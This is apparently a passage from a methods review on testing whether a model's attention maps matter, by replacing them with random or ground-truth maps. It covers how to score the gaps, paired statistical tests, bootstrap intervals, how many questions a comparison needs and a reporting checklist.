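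Random controls can mislead when there are too few of them. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed the head that had seemed most important in a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. Removing three heads picked at random from early layers, one at a time, changed accuracy by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. If the draw had missed the third head, the control might have suggested that random heads hardly matter.

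If one head in 20 were that important, three random draws would miss all such heads 86% of the time, and 20 draws would miss them all 36% of the time. Mishra doesn't conclude anything from the test, and notes that the model may have lost the ability to produce readable answers rather than the ability to reason.

### Recent correlations between attention and accuracy

Some 2026 studies still rely on correlations, as Chen and colleagues did before they replaced any attention maps. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages or methods for one multimodal model. It measured the share of layers in which a single image token received more than 15% of the attention, a pattern known as an attention sink. That share fell from 96.9% to 46.9% and then 40.6%, while accuracy rose from 48.8% to 53.8% and then 54.4%.

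The model has 32 layers, so the last step is a difference of two layers. Training changed much else about the model, so three pairs of figures can't show that fewer sinks caused the improvement. The figures also don't show whether more attention went to the right region.

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, did measure attention to a particular region. On 200 visual puzzles, such as mental rotation and paper folding, with pictures as answer options, they recorded how much attention went to the correct option while a model wrote out its reasoning. This correlated with accuracy at 0.34, and at 0.41 when they corrected for places that attract attention whatever the question, as Zhang and colleagues had done. These correlations correspond to 12% and 17% of the variation in accuracy.

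The data don't establish either of the conclusions that Sinha and colleagues draw: that attention to the right place is "necessary but not sufficient", and that models know where to look but not how to reason about what is there. With a correlation of this size, a model could still answer many questions correctly with little attention on the correct option, so the correlation doesn't show that such attention is necessary. And when the model answered wrongly, the correct option received hardly more attention than the others (0.18 against 0.17), which isn't evidence that the model was attending to the right place.

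The answer could also cause the attention. A model that has already selected option C may attend to C as it writes its conclusion. Replacing the attention map could distinguish these explanations, but an oracle map that pointed to the correct option would give the answer away. The map would have to point to the parts of the puzzle needed to solve it, such as the folds in the paper.

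## How should the gaps be measured and reported?

Researchers who run a replacement test should report the model's accuracy under each kind of attention, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and an interval around each gap. Chen and colleagues gave only the two gaps. A single score that combines the gaps to compare models is easy to misread.

### Where learned attention falls between the two references

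Let $R$ be accuracy with random attention, $M$ accuracy with the model's own learned attention, and $G$ accuracy with ground-truth attention. The position of learned attention between the two reference points is

$$P = \frac{M - R}{G - R}$$

It is 0 if learned attention does no better than random attention, and 1 if it does as well as ground-truth attention. For the 2022 figures, read as percentage points, $P$ is 7.39/15.39, or 48%. (Relative changes would give the same result, because the starting accuracy cancels out.)

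If UpDown scored 51.31% before its attention was replaced, the 7.39 points are about 14% of its accuracy, so a $P$ of 48% doesn't mean that 48% of its accuracy is due to attention. $P$ also depends on more than the model's own maps. If better annotations doubled the oracle gap to 16 points, $P$ would fall to 32% without any change to UpDown. And a model that scores 90%, 91% and 92% with random, learned and ground-truth attention has the same $P$ as one that scores 20%, 50% and 80%.

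The choice of lower reference can change $P$ even more. In the test of answer-time attention in *Beyond Visual Memory*, one model got 47% of the selected questions right with transplanted attention, 42% with entropy-matched random attention and 60% with oracle attention. $P$ is therefore 5/18, or 28%, if random attention is the lower reference, but 47/60, or 78%, if the reference is the model without any replacement, which scored zero by design. Changing the kind of random map can have a similar effect. If concentrated random maps lowered UpDown's score by 15 points (an invented figure) instead of 7.39, $P$ would rise from 48% to 65%.

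When $G$ and $R$ are close together, a small error in either has a large effect on $P$. If accuracy is 60% with random attention, 61% with learned attention and 62% with ground-truth attention, $P$ is 50%, but it would be 100% if $G$ were one point lower and 33% if $G$ were one point higher.

$P$ can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Knyazev and colleagues' results on graphs include two extreme cases, if we use their separately trained networks without attention as the lower reference. In counting green nodes on larger graphs, the scores were 71% without attention, 13% with learned attention and 100% with ground-truth attention, so $P$ is −200%. On clean images of digits, the scores were 97.4%, 94.6% and 96.9%, in the same order. Learned attention did worst, yet $P$ is +560% because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

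Researchers have run into the same problems with a similar score for parts of language models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a set of connected components in GPT-2 that supposedly completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score is the percentage of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that remains when experimenters disable the rest of the model. The original study reported 87%. Disabling individual connections instead of whole components gave a median well over 100%, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

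Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages for individual sentences gave much higher scores than dividing one average by the other. Averaging positions across question types can cause the same problem. Suppose learned attention gains 10 of a possible 20 points on one type and 2 of a possible 0.5 on another. The two positions are 50% and 400%, which average 225%. If both types are equally common, the position calculated from overall accuracy is 59%. The overall calculation is safer, but readers still need $R$, $M$ and $G$ to interpret it.

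### Comparing answers to the same questions

The model answers every question under each kind of attention, so the analysis should compare those answers question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions it gets right with learned attention and wrong with random attention, and let $c$ be the number for which the reverse is true. With $N$ questions, the random gap is $(b-c)/N$.

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If the two kinds of attention were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

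$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For example, suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right with learned attention and 430 with random attention, with $b = 120$ and $c = 50$. The statistic is 28.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the 7-point gap.

An interval shows how large the gap might be. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) calculates the standard error of a paired difference as

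$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

In the example, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 9.5 points. If we treated the two accuracies as unpaired, as though they came from different questions, the interval would widen to 2.6 to 11.4 points. In that study, which compared language models before and after further training, paired standard errors were 18% to 91% as large as unpaired ones.

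When few answers change, the result can depend on the version of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 161 cancer patients who received additional therapy. Sixteen went from an incomplete to a complete response, and six went the other way. The usual approximation gives a p-value of 0.033, while an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives 0.053. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.035 here. It kept false positives below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, while they found the exact version too conservative.

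A paired bootstrap can provide an interval for $P$. McNemar's test can't, because it compares only two conditions. In the bootstrap, the experimenter draws $N$ questions at random from the original $N$, allowing repeats, keeps each question's outcomes under all three kinds of attention together, and recalculates $P$. After repeating this several thousand times, the experimenter takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

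Resampling should keep related questions together. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) resampled its 304 database queries with all of each query's results kept together, because each query appeared in many conditions and resampling single results would have understated the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' eye-tracking set has 1,422 questions on only 987 photographs, so an analysis of it should likewise resample photographs, keeping each one's questions together.

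The interval for a ratio can be very wide, even when the denominator is large. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, removing the image lowered accuracy by 62 points. Giving the model the latent vectors it had produced with the image recovered 7.8% of that loss, but with 58 examples the interval ran from −15.2% to 28.6%.

### Variation across random maps

A random gap is uncertain for two reasons. Another set of questions would give a different result, and so would another draw of random maps. More maps per question reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. With $K$ independent maps for each of $N$ questions, the variance of the estimated gap is

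$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance across questions of the average gap on each question, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance across maps for one question.

In an invented example with 1,000 questions, the random map affects the answer on 300. For each of those 300, the model is right with half of all random maps. With learned attention, it gets 220 of the 300 right. On the other 700, both kinds of attention give the same result. The accuracy gap is therefore 7 percentage points. Its standard error is 1.2 points with one random map per question and 0.88 with ten. No number of maps can bring it below 0.84, so reducing it further requires more questions.

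Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same distinction for language models whose answers vary between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

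Researchers often repeat a whole test a few times and report the spread of the overall accuracies. This spread leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions and is an imprecise measure of variation between draws. In a simulation that Wang describes, with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of this variation based on the overall accuracies had about 500 times the variance of one based on the results for each question.

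The estimate from individual questions works only if each question gets its own random draw. If all questions share one random map, an unlucky map can harm many answers at once, and adding questions doesn't average this out. The experimenter then has to repeat the test with many maps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows a good way to report the results: it compares each set of connections found in a language model with 100 random sets of the same size and gives the real set's rank among them.

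### How many questions does a comparison need?

For the model discussed above, the transplant in *Beyond Visual Memory* beat random attention by 5 points on 45 questions, with an interval from −6 to +16. The half-width of that interval is 11 points. Half-widths shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so bringing this one down to 5 points would take

$$45 \times \left(\frac{11}{5}\right)^2 \approx 218$$

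or roughly 220 questions.

That would barely be enough. If the true difference were 5 points, the interval would typically run from about 0 to 10, and about half of such experiments would fail to exclude zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero would require about 445 questions. The study found 433 more questions in two other benchmarks that this model answered correctly only with latent tokens, so a larger test seems feasible.

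Even these estimates are uncertain, because the published interval suggests that the transplant and the random map led to different outcomes on only about six of the 45 questions, or 13%. If the true share were 20%, narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 300 questions. The 2025 position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the normal approximation tends to understate uncertainty badly on small benchmarks.

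To show that two kinds of attention are equally good, the experimenter can choose beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 2 points either way, and check whether the whole interval falls within those limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence limits of this kind. An interval from −6 to +16 would fail such a test by a wide margin.

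### Separating looking from recognizing

A two-by-two test can measure how much attention and recognition depend on each other. The model answers the same questions under each combination of attention (learned or ground-truth) and object features (from a detector or from annotations).

The same trained classifier has to accept features from both a detector's predictions and the annotations. Describing every region by its object class and attributes can make this possible, since either source can supply them. Kervadec and colleagues made a similar switch but did not combine it with ground-truth attention. Training should include both kinds of description, because a classifier trained on only one may do badly on the other due to unfamiliarity.

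UpDown computes its attention weights from the region features, so better features would also change the learned map. To keep the two factors separate, the experimenter should always compute the learned map from the detected features, then apply it to whichever features the test uses.

The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Attention | Detected features | Ground-truth features |
|---|---|---|
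| Learned | 50% | 60% |
| Ground truth | 58% | 85% |

Ground-truth attention adds 8 points with detected features and 25 with ground-truth features. The difference between these gains is the interaction:

$$(85 - 60) - (58 - 50) = 17$$

Better attention alone accounts for 8 points of the 35-point improvement, better features alone account for 10, and the other 17 appear only when the model has both. An oracle gap of 8 points would therefore greatly understate how much accurate attention could help a model that recognized objects well.

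An interaction can also be negative. Suppose the model answers correctly when the attention weight on the bag, multiplied by how clearly its features identify it as a bag, exceeds a threshold. The weight is 0.3 with learned attention and 0.9 with ground-truth attention, and the clarity is 0.4 with detected features and 1 with ground-truth features. The product is then 0.12 with neither improvement, 0.36 with better attention, 0.30 with better features and 0.90 with both. If the threshold is 0.5, the model needs both improvements, so the question increases the interaction. If the threshold is 0.25, either improvement is enough, so the question decreases the interaction. The overall interaction averages over both kinds of question, so a value near zero doesn't show that the effects of attention and features are independent.

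A paired bootstrap, which resamples questions and keeps each question's four outcomes together, gives a confidence interval for the interaction. McNemar's test compares only two cells at a time. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used it for such pairwise comparisons in a larger crossed experiment, which ran the same 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of prompt instructions.

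### Checking the replacement and reporting it

Before trying any substitute map, the experimenter should save the model's own map, write it back through the replacement code and confirm that every answer stays the same. If an answer changes, the code is altering something besides the map, such as the numerical precision or the order of the regions. Comparing the scores behind the answers is a stricter test, because a small error may change the scores without changing the answer.

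*Beyond Visual Memory* reports a similar check for its latent vectors. After the vectors were written back, accuracy was the same in four of the six models and 1.8 points lower in the other two, a difference of one question out of the 57 in that test.

Code that targets the wrong head could still pass this check by saving and restoring that head's map perfectly. Huang therefore also tested that the corrected code for GPT-2 changed only the chosen head's contribution, and that switching off the intervention restored the original output exactly.

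A report of a replacement test should state:

- the accuracy with learned, random and ground-truth attention, on which questions, and by type of question
- how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right under each replacement, with an interval for each gap
- how the experimenter drew the random maps, how concentrated they were, how many each question received, and whether questions shared them
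- how the ground-truth maps combine several reasoning steps and treat objects that are absent from the image
- for a transformer, which layers, heads and tokens the replacement affected, whether the image kept its total share of attention, and whether the experimenter chose these settings on separate questions
- whether the answers stayed the same when the code wrote the model's own map back.
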